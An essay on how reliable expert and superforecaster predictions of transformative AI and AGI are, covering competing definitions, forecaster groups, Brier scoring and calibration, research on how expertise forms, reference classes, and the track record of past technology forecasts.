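# Expert opinion on transformative AI: how far it can be trusted about an event no one has experienced

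## What is being forecast, and who is asked

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Many people put dates and probabilities on its arrival, including scientists who publish on machine learning, heads of AI companies, economists, researchers who study the dangers of AI, and forecasters known for their work on other subjects, mostly geopolitics. Their dates range from the next few years to the next century, and the outcomes they expect range from great prosperity to human extinction. How much these opinions are worth is an open question, because no one has experienced the event.

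Part of the trouble starts before any forecasting does, because people use the same few words for different events.

### The terms

The term "transformative AI" comes from the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written there, added more concrete tests to the comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. AI would count as transformative if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing the technology behind such a transition. It would also count if it could perform, at about the cost of human labour, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages. Surveillance systems, autonomous weapons or other technology built around AI would count if they became the main driver of a change on that scale.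 A system could pass one of these tests while lacking many human abilities; for example, one that was excellent at designing experiments but very poor at everything else might pass.

Readers tend to underrate the size of the change being forecast. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Karnofsky's colleague Luke Muehlhauser charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history. The first industrial revolution moved them far more than the Black Death, the two world wars or the later industrial revolutions did. Commentators usually use "fourth industrial revolution" to mean a much smaller change than the first.

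Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive work, but definitions vary considerably. METR's *AGI*, a short history by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, cites a 1997 definition about machines usable in any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's charter describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but Marcus, in *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, notes that in February 2023 the company described AGI as systems generally smarter than humans. The policy researcher Helen Toner imagines a discussion of AGI in which one person means a 2025 chatbot with access to tools, another means AI that could run civilisation without us, and a third means a conscious replica of the human brain.

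The choice of definition can move a forecast by many years, as an invented example shows. Two forecasters agree about everything AI will be able to do in every year from now to 2060. The first uses *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI with the cognitive range and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper splits these into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and reading. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and zero for storing long-term memories. The second forecaster uses the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It requires a commercial system to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both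 forecasters expect AI to score 100% on the ten abilities in 2029 and to meet the second definition in 2050. Asked for the date of AGI, the first says 2029 and the second says 2050, a 21-year gap that comes entirely from their definitions.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that they measure human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and that their score does not directly predict automation.

Some disagreements over dates are substantive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* contrasts two well-known forecasters: Eli Lifland, who expects AGI fairly soon, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is several decades away. They differ crucially on how much a high score on a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems) indicates progress towards human-level AI. Two people can therefore agree on what AGI means and predict the same scores, but still expect it at different dates.

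Two further terms come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which 2,778 researchers answered. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. For HLMI, respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, so it could exist while radiographers still had jobs. Although the two ideas sound almost identical, the combined answers gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116.

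The singularity is the most dramatic of these events and the hardest to define. It is a hypothesised period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange to foresee. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI does nearly all research, including research on AI, and so speeds up its own improvement. AI Impacts asked its respondents about a version of this, called an "intelligence explosion", in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. Forecasting a singularity in the full sense is odd, because the forecaster gives a date for it but claims not to know what comes after.

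### Dates and consequences

A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. It is best expressed as a probability for each date, because "2040" alone could mean a near-certainty or a 50% chance of arrival by then. An outcome forecast is about how advanced AI will affect the world, including growth, jobs and human survival. AI Impacts separated the two by asking respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among five long-run results from "extremely good" to "extremely bad".

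The two kinds of forecast require different knowledge. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a company's announcement of AGI would not by itself change anything for businesses or policymakers, because crossing a capability threshold does not suddenly increase AI's effects. If they are right, knowing exactly when AGI will arrive would still leave most of the question about its outcome unanswered.

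Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so to date it, a forecaster has to predict both the machines and what society does with them. Answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggest how far forecasts of transformative AI can differ from forecasts of AGI. In spring 2026 its experts gave an average chance of 35% that by 2040 AI will have mattered at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Their median answers on AGI, under the professional standard above, imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039. The comparison is rough because it sets averages against medians, but it fits Karnofsky's view that AI could transform the world without being general.

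### The groups of experts

In *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd (2025) found that no one is an expert on this question. Several groups know something relevant, but each has its own defects. 80,000 Hours' updated version, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, lists the year by which each group saw a 25% chance of AGI: 2026 for company leaders, 2027 for users of the public forecasting site Metaculus (they have since moved to 2029), about 2032 for published AI researchers, and 2047 for a panel of superforecasters. The estimates differ partly because the groups defined AGI differently and partly because some forecasts are older; the superforecasters answered in 2022, before ChatGPT. Todd concludes that expert opinion can neither establish nor exclude AGI before 2030, and prefers to reason about the question directly.

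That is a good sceptical place to start, but "no group is expert" covers several quite different kinds of ignorance.

Machine-learning researchers understand how the systems work. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six leading venues, which selects for the ability to write good papers. As 80,000 Hours notes, a specialist in one type of algorithm may not be good at judging trends across the whole field. In 2016, Karnofsky worried that survey respondents answer off the cuff and rarely break the problem into parts they could investigate. His *AI Timelines* (2021) compared relying on AI researchers alone to relying on solar or oil companies for forecasts of climate change. AI researchers have part of the picture, but building a technology is a different activity from forecasting it. Researchers also tend to be enthusiastic about their field, which may lead them to forecast earlier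 dates.

Company leaders can see systems that nobody outside has tried. 80,000 Hours counts them among the most accurate groups on recent progress, but too optimistic over the longer run. They are also raising money on the strength of their predictions, and they have some power over how AGI is defined. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems already are AGI against competing definitions, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held under a definition based on task performance and failed under several others. Whoever sets the definition therefore decides when someone can announce success, and company valuations, regulation and contracts may depend on that announcement. The forecasting company FutureSearch observes that most famous names make no specific predictions and rarely revise the ones they do make,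 so outsiders often have no record to hold them to.

Economists are missing from Todd's list, though the Forecasting Research Institute includes them in its panel. They study how machines have affected wages and output in the past, and questions such as whether the world economy could grow by more than 30% a year are closer to their expertise than to an engineer's. But they have to rely on someone else's assumption about what the machines will be able to do, and no past economy has had machines that could do everything. Few economists stand to gain from an early date. Any stake they have is probably in the models of ordinary growth on which they built their careers.

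AI risk researchers have thought about the question longest. Karnofsky, who belongs to this group, says that no job or credential makes anyone an expert on it, and accepts the complaint that the discussion is "small, homogeneous and insular". For example, his main technical advisers in 2016 were three close friends, one of whom, Dario Amodei, now runs the AI company Anthropic. Many of the reports behind his 2021 estimate came from Open Philanthropy, which he then co-led. He disclosed all this, and outside specialists reviewed most of the reports. Still, people join this group because they think AI is dangerous, so high estimates of risk within it partly reflect who joined. Their funding also depends on other people sharing their worry.

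Superforecasters are the only group whose members qualify by forecasting. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a white paper on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, most earned the title in an earlier geopolitical tournament and the rest through high accuracy on a public site, Good Judgment Open. The white paper cites evidence that their accuracy on geopolitical questions persisted over several years, so luck is a poor explanation for it. Most know little about AI, and nobody has shown that skill at forecasting next year's elections extends to a novel event decades away. They also have an interest in the answer, because Good Judgment, the company that recruits them, sells forecasting. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputed reports of how soon AI would forecast better than they do.

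### How to score a forecast

If credentials settle so little, a track record would be better. The standard way to compute one comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something other than what they believed. For a yes/no event the usual form is

Brier score = (p − o)²

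where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Saying 50% earns 0.25 either way. (Brier's own version also counts the squared error on "no", which doubles every figure.)

Forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is q but announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when p equals q. Someone who believes 70% and says so can expect a score of 0.21, which would rise to 0.30 if they announced 100% instead.

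Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they put at 70% will happen. Brier gives an example of poor calibration. In one run of 85 rain forecasts, it rained about half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more. Even well-calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't show which days are more likely to be wet.

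Judging the accuracy of probability forecasts requires many of them. WMO's *WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research*, a guide for meteorologists, warns that a single probability forecast is difficult to verify, and transformative AI is a single event. Suppose a bold forecaster gives it a 60% chance by 2040 and a cautious one gives it 10%. If it arrives by then, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.81, where lower is better. The gap is large but not decisive, because events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. An observer who had thought the two equally credible should now favour the bold one by six to one. If 2040 passes without it, the observer should favour the cautious one by only nine to four. Either outcome provides some evidence about which forecaster to trust, but too late to help anyone prepare.

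Rare events make forecasters even harder to judge. A person who each year puts the chance of transformative AI at 1% will get an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0001 every year until it arrives, and then 0.98. We could learn nothing from a long run of excellent scores about that person's judgment in the year it arrives.

The company leaders in Todd's review gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2026 but did not define it clearly, so even with 2026 nearly over, nobody can say with authority whether it has arrived. Even an undisputed miss would be consistent with their forecast, which implied a 75% chance that AGI would not arrive by then. The best anyone can do is score the same people on nearer-term questions that have already resolved, such as AI's results in 2025 and 2026, and then argue that their skill carries over.

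### Three senses of "meaningful"

If a survey of researchers gives 2045 as the median date for AGI, its defenders and critics may be judging it by different standards. They may be asking whether AGI will arrive around then, whether the survey accurately reports what the field believes, right or wrong, or whether it helps someone make a better decision. In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) drew much the same distinctions for weather forecasts. He called a forecast's match with events "quality", its benefit to users "value", and its match with the forecaster's real judgment "consistency". To report the beliefs of a field, a survey needs both consistency and a representative sample.

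A forecast can have one of these virtues and lack another. WMO's example of high quality with little value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Conversely, a model that predicts thunderstorms in the right region but the wrong spots will score badly but may still be very useful to the person writing the public forecast. The guide also says a forecaster may be justified in overforecasting fog at an airport, where a miss is far more serious than a false alarm. Similarly, a researcher who exaggerates a danger from AI so that people will prepare may be doing them a service, but is no longer reporting a belief, so nobody should read the number as a prediction.

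Todd argues that we should take early dates seriously, just as you wouldn't shrug and board an aeroplane if 30% of experts said it was going to explode and 70% said it wasn't. This is an argument about decisions, and it is persuasive partly because of the word "experts". Aircraft engineers have seen aeroplanes fail. By Todd's own account, nobody has comparable experience with AGI, so the view of 30% of AI experts deserves less weight than that of 30% of aircraft engineers, though it may still deserve enough to act on.

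People who agree that the forecasts are unreliable disagree about how reliable they must be to guide policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the chance of catastrophe are speculation presented as measurement, and that governments should not base policy on them. Karnofsky replies to doubts of this general kind that a mature field of experts may take decades to form, and that waiting for one could mean missing the event. How precise an estimate needs to be depends on the decision. If a precaution is worth taking whether the chance of catastrophe is 5% or 50%, it hardly matters that nobody can tell which is right. But when a precaution is justified at 10% and not at 1%, the decision depends on a distinction that no forecaster has shown they can draw.

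## How expertise is acquired, and what is missing for a first-time event

Telling a 1% chance from a 10% chance is a skill, and psychologists know a fair amount about how people acquire such skills. They have studied why long experience makes some professionals very good but leaves others, who are just as confident, little better than beginners.

### When experience produces skill

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) is the best-known account of how expertise is acquired. The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and admired expert intuition, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree, but after several years of joint work they concluded that each had been right about the professions he knew best.

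Klein's commanders rarely compared options. They recognised the kind of fire in front of them, thought of one plausible response, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed to work. Nurses in neonatal intensive care could spot babies with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found real signs behind the judgments. Some of these signs were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

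Kahneman's early experience was different. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

Kahneman and Klein trace the difference to two conditions. There must be valid cues, meaning stable relationships between what a person can observe and what happens next, and the person must have learned them through long practice with quick, unequivocal feedback. There are usually signs before a burning building collapses, for example, and a commander who misreads them soon finds out. Valid cues can still be fallible, which is why good poker players lose many hands. But Kahneman and Klein describe long-term political forecasting and predicting the price of individual shares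 as "zero-validity" environments, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They attribute the difficulty of political forecasting more to the unpredictability of history than to the forecasters. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, in ways nobody can specify.

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that researchers disagreed about experts because they had studied different kinds. Sceptics had mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and admirers people whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists. Shanteau found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots and chess masters, and poor performance in stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor, for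 example, may be good at checking accounts receivable but bad at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and believe it is the norm. It also leads to overconfidence, because neither the professionals nor the people who consult them can easily tell where the skill ends.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is accurate and plentiful, and "wicked" if it is poor, misleading or missing. His example is a New York physician of the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were obvious. He diagnosed it by feeling patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his diagnoses invariably came true.

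Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, distinguish kind environments from wicked ones by comparing the setting in which people learn something with the setting in which they use it. They imagine a personnel manager who selects job candidates with a test. If future candidates resemble past ones, the environment is kind, even if the test predicts performance only roughly. But a manager who has never hired anyone who scored below 10 has no idea how such candidates would perform, and hiring more high scorers won't help. People tend to assume that the two settings match, and even those who know that cases are missing may have no sound way to correct for them.

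Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under conditions that researchers can specify.

### Three questions about AI

Forecasters can try to predict next year's score on a particular benchmark, when transformative AI will arrive, and what it will do. The conditions for developing skill are missing to a different degree for each of these predictions.

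*Valid cues.* Benchmark scores have risen for years along with the computing power and money spent on training, so forecasters have trends to work from, although trends can break. These trends also bear on when transformative AI will arrive, but nobody knows how much computing power or what score would be enough. The consequences depend on laws, wars and elections as well as on the technology, so forecasters of those consequences work in something close to what Kahneman and Klein call a zero-validity environment.

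A keen forecaster could get practice by making a hundred forecasts of AI benchmark scores a year, because developers release new models every few months and there are dozens of benchmarks. For forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, the only outcome anyone has been able to learn from is that it has not arrived yet. The closest anyone can get to practice at forecasting its consequences is forecasting the effects of weaker AI.

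*Feedback.* Forecasters can check a predicted benchmark score against the published result within months. A forecast of transformative AI may take decades to resolve, and people may then dispute whether the event has happened. Forecasts of its consequences are even harder to check. If unemployment rises, economists could argue for years about whether AI caused it. Forecasts can also affect the outcomes they predict. A warning that leads governments to take precautions may later look like a false alarm, and a forecast that AGI will arrive early can attract investment that brings it sooner.

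Learning from experience requires the future to resemble the past. Next year's AI models will probably resemble this year's, so experience is a fairly good guide to benchmark scores until they approach 100%. It is a worse guide to when transformative AI will arrive, because forecasters have only seen AI that was not yet transformative. It is worse still for the consequences, because humans have been the most capable planners throughout recorded history.

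Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, reached a similar conclusion about timelines. They checked timeline prediction against a list of task features that help experts perform well, drawn partly from Shanteau, such as repetition, feedback and problems that can be broken into smaller ones. The only feature they found that clearly applied was that people expect some AI forecasts to be wrong.

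Armstrong and Sotala tried to confirm this with 95 predictions of human-level AI. They found that gaps of fifty years were common and that experts' dates looked just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so people such as the futurist Ray Kurzweil counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong sorted the same data by occupation, 54% of predictions by AGI researchers were for dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The samples are small and don't show which group was more accurate, but the data no longer support the claim that experts and non-experts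 make similar predictions.

### The argument from missing analogues

These failures suggest an argument against listening to experts on transformative AI at all:

1. People become skilled at forecasting a kind of event only by forecasting many events of that kind and finding out how they did.
2. Nobody has seen transformative AI arrive, or practised on anything similar enough.
3. So nobody is skilled at forecasting it.
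4. A forecast deserves extra weight because of who made it only if that person is skilled at forecasting such events.
5. So experts' forecasts of transformative AI deserve no more weight than anyone else's.

Step 1 is roughly true of intuition, the subject Kahneman and Klein were writing about, but it is false of calculation, since an engineer can work out whether a bridge of a new design will stand without having seen similar ones fall. The argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt a researcher who answers a survey off the cuff than one who shows their working.

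The first half of step 2 is true, but the second half depends on what counts as similar enough. The agricultural and industrial revolutions were similar in scale to transformative AI, but studying them doesn't give today's forecasters practice at predicting unknown outcomes, because they already know how both turned out.

Step 3 follows from the first two steps, but it applies only to the event as a whole. If expertise is usually fractionated, some people could be good at forecasting chip production or the spread of new software and still have no skill at forecasting transformative AI.

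Step 4 is the weakest, because people can deserve extra weight for what they know as well as for how well they forecast. An engineer who has used an unreleased model, for example, has evidence that most people lack. But knowledge does not guarantee accurate forecasts. Intelligence analysts may know a great deal about a conflict and still predict its long-term course badly.

If confident expert predictions about transformative AI deserve little deference, that applies to "not this century" as much as to "by 2028", so the conclusion would not support people who think transformative AI is far away. Armstrong and Sotala advise being much less certain of any date, and a person who is very uncertain about when something will happen has to give some probability to its happening soon.

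### Which past cases count

A forecaster without practised judgment can still look for similar past cases and count how often they had a given outcome. But every event belongs to many classes, and the outcome is more frequent in some than in others. The chance that a 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons will die this year could be estimated from the death rate among 60-year-olds, smokers or runners, and each rate gives a different answer. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

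Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the reference class problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide decisions, although many philosophers regard it as a problem only for people who define probability as frequency. He thinks part of the problem disappears if we accept that all probabilities are conditional. A runner would then have no single chance of dying, only a chance given their age, or given their age and smoking. But he concedes that this doesn't tell us which condition to use when we have to make a decision.

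Advanced AI shows how much can depend on the choice. Suppose the question is whether it will cause humanity to die out or to lose control of its future for good. A simple way to turn a count of past cases into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession. It starts by treating every possible frequency as equally likely. If something happened in *s* of *n* past cases, its probability in the next case is

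(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The table applies the rule to three classes. The figure of a hundred inventions is a made-up round number. The four species are Neanderthals, Denisovans and two small-bodied island species, all probably still alive when modern humans began to spread across the world.

| Class | Past cases | Cases in which the existing humans died out or lost control | Probability for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
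| New technology | 100 major inventions | 0 | 1/102, or about 1% |
| Industrial revolution | 2 (farming and industry) | 0 | 1/4, or 25% |
| New intelligent species | 4 other human species | 4 | 5/6, or about 83% |

None of these numbers is robust. A historian who counted a thousand inventions would get 0.1% in the first row. The 25% comes mostly from the rule, which gives 50% with no cases and is applied here to only two. Scientists still disagree about how far modern humans caused the extinctions in the third row, and some of those species interbred with us. A forecaster who used all animals that have lived alongside humans would include rats and chickens, which have done well, at least in numbers. The zeros may also be weaker evidence than they look, since nobody would be here to count an invention that had wiped us out. Hogarth and colleagues include this kind of survivorship bias among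 the features of a wicked environment.

Timeline forecasts have the same problem. The economist Robin Hanson puts AI in a class with earlier economic revolutions and infers from their timing that another is due. Other forecasters class it with computer hardware, which has improved at a steady exponential rate. Armstrong and Sotala compare such models by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether each would still have held. The hardware trend seems to depend on little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. Hanson's model conflicts with many plausible views of history, such as the view that industrialisation depended on Protestantism and Protestantism on the accident of Martin Luther. The test shows what someone who accepts Hanson's model has to believe, but it doesn't refute the model.

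A forecaster can make some progress by asking why the cases in a class turned out as they did. If other human species died out because they had to compete with a more capable group with its own aims, the comparison is worrying only if AI will have its own aims and the power to pursue them, which a forecaster can't determine by counting cases.

### Vinge's argument

The best-known argument that we cannot see past the arrival of advanced AI relies on a comparison between humans and other animals. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that once something more intelligent than humans drives progress, progress will become much faster and will include the creation of still more intelligent beings, at shorter and shorter intervals. He argued that the resulting world will differ from ours as much as ours differs from that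 of other animals, so at that point "our models must be discarded". Vinge reported that science-fiction writers, whose job is to imagine such things, already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

Yet Vinge, relying largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If Vinge is right, forecasts of what happens after it arrives are unreliable, but forecasts of when it will arrive don't have the same problem, because they depend on developments that happen before it arrives. Some outcome forecasts would also be unaffected, since AI could transform the economy without being more intelligent than people.

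Vinge also made several forecasts about the other side of his wall. He thought that humans might go extinct, that attempts to confine a superhuman machine would fail, and that machines of roughly human ability would still have plenty of uses. People can sometimes predict a result without predicting the steps that lead to it. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster cannot predict the grandmaster's moves but can be fairly sure of losing, because the beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win. The aims of a superhuman machine may be unknown, and as long as they are, much of what lies beyond Vinge's wall will be hard to predict.

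### Forecasting without precedents

Defenders of forecasting have three main replies to all this.

Every event is unprecedented in some way. The next election will be the first with those candidates in that year, and every patient has a medical history that no doctor has seen before. We forecast elections and treat patients anyway, because most of the differences don't matter. So the newness of transformative AI is not, by itself, much reason to distrust expert opinion about it.

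This reply works well for next year's benchmark scores. It also works for the early effects of AI on jobs, as long as AI takes over some tasks and leaves the rest to people, as earlier machines did. It fails when the new feature changes the process that produced the old pattern. If AI takes over most AI research, the speed of past progress may be a poor guide to what follows, because human researchers set that speed. Similarly, the history of automation is about workers who could move to jobs that machines couldn't do, so we can learn little from it about an economy without such jobs.

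Another reply is that forecasters can split a new event into parts that have precedents, as Armstrong and Sotala recommend. Several parts of the AI question suit this method, since there are records of how fast chip production grows, how long power stations take to build and how quickly businesses adopt new software.

An invented example shows where this stops. Suppose transformative AI by 2040 requires that computing power keeps growing, that this growth then produces AI with the necessary abilities, and that businesses then adopt it widely. Records of earlier technology might support 80% for the first and 70% for the third. If the second is 10%, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7, or about 6%. If the second is 90%, the chance is about 50%. So the two parts with precedents rule out anything above 56%, but within that limit almost everything depends on the part that has none. (The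 calculation also leaves out other routes, such as a breakthrough that needs no extra computing power.)

Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" helps explain why the middle part is so hard. People are quite good at predicting how long a large amount of ordinary work will take, but not when someone will have a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala's example of a problem that needed insight was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with prime numbers, and they noted that mathematicians seldom try to predict when such problems will be solved. A forecast based on grind is reasonable only if its author can show that no new ideas are needed, and they found that many authors did not show this.

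Splitting the question is less useful for consequences, because the parts affect one another. For example, the number of jobs AI replaces and the way governments respond each depend partly on the other.

The third reply is that a causal model can predict what nobody has observed. Physicists can calculate a route that no spacecraft has taken because they know the laws that govern its motion. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases and concluded that models are better than expert judgment.

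Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Simple formulas beat human judges in 63 of them and lost in only 8. But Kahneman and Klein add that such a formula needs a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change, and transformative AI offers neither. A causal model can do without similar cases only if someone has tested its laws elsewhere, as people have for some parts of the AI question. Physics and engineering limit how much computation a given supply of electricity can support, and so how many AI systems can run at once. Proposals to build AI by scanning and simulating a human brain yield predictions that researchers can check along the way.

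No tested law links computing power to the ability to run a company or make a scientific discovery, so a causal model of timelines relies on someone's judgment at its most important step. Models of the consequences need many more such judgments, including how much control people will keep over the machines and how they will use it. Writing these judgments down lets critics see which assumption they reject, but putting a guess about human control into a model doesn't make the guess more reliable.

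## How well experts have forecast technology in the past

The largest collection of scored expert forecasts comes from politics. For about twenty years from the mid-1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on political and economic affairs. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) analyses more than 80,000 of their probability estimates. Many questions had three possible answers, for example that a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay about the same.

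As a group, the experts did little better, if at all, than someone who gave each answer a one-in-three chance. Specialists barely beat well-informed people from other fields, and both did worse than simple rules, such as assuming that the latest trend would continue. About 15% of the events that experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain did not. How people thought mattered more than their credentials. Forecasters who drew on many ideas and doubted all of them did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The second group did especially badly on long-range questions in their own specialty.

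Tetlock wrote precise questions before anyone knew the answers, asked experts for probabilities, and compared their forecasts with those of simple rules. Hardly anyone has done this for technology. Researchers who score old technology forecasts usually start with a book or report from decades ago, and have to work out what it predicted and how confident its authors were.

### A hundred inventions for the year 2000

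In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a founding text of professional futurism. It listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports how eight judges from industry and universities rated each forecast on a scale from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 ("Okay") or better, the threshold for counting as accurate.

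The forecasts the judges rated highest included cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to homes. They rated human hibernation and mining by nuclear explosion lowest. When Albright grouped the forecasts into nine fields, those about computers and communication were about 80% correct, while those in every other field were less than about 50% correct. Albright attributes the difference to long trends of rising capability and falling cost that computing and communication already had by 1967, which Kahn and Wiener could project forward.

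Getting 45% right is respectable for a list with items as ambitious as hibernation, but Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected far more. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the claims that these innovations were very likely. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean they expected 90–95 of the 100 to come true. His best evidence is a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Those odds are equivalent to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they should have considered everything on the main list more than 83% likely.

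If Kahn and Wiener had put 90% on each of the 100 forecasts and 45 came true, their average Brier score would have been 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Someone who said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is much better. Kahn and Wiener could have objected that they wrote in the book that it was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser is unconvinced, since the book contains hundreds of statements that read most naturally as predictions.

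An older study by George Wise, described in O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*, also found that accuracy varied by field. Wise sorted forecasts into 18 areas of technology. The share that came true ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area.

### Whether something will happen, and when

In 2012 Carie Mullins of the Tauri Group, a consultancy, completed a study for the US Office of the Secretary of Defense on what makes technology forecasts accurate. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), Mullins found that the forecasting method and the time horizon affected accuracy more than most other features, and warned against forecasts without dates, measurements or testable events. Mullins also co-wrote the shorter journal version, *An examination of factors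 affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which tested nine features and found that only method and horizon had a statistically significant effect.

Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted date. A forecast made in 2000 for 2010, for example, succeeded if the event happened between 2007 and 2013. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38–39% of these forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten years ahead, but only 14% of longer ones did. The success rate fell even though the rule is more lenient at longer horizons, allowing a 12-year window for a 20-year forecast. Fye and colleagues also discarded horizons beyond 20 years as outliers, so the 14% applies only to forecasts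 between 10 and 20 years ahead.

Expert forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, but quantitative methods, such as fitting a trend, were better at getting the date right. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods at predicting when. If that holds for AI, researchers deserve more trust when they say that human-level AI is possible than when they say it will arrive in 2045. But the experts and the trend-fitters forecast different things. The experts may have chosen events that were likely to happen eventually, and the trend-fitters may have chosen quantities that were already changing steadily.

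Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, judged past forecasts much more favourably. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists marked them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), giving each forecast at least four marks. A forecast counted as entirely true if anyone, anywhere in the world, had tested a complete working system, put one on sale or used one, even experimentally. The average mark was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and cyber warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about physical ones, such as guns and armour, averaged 0.65.

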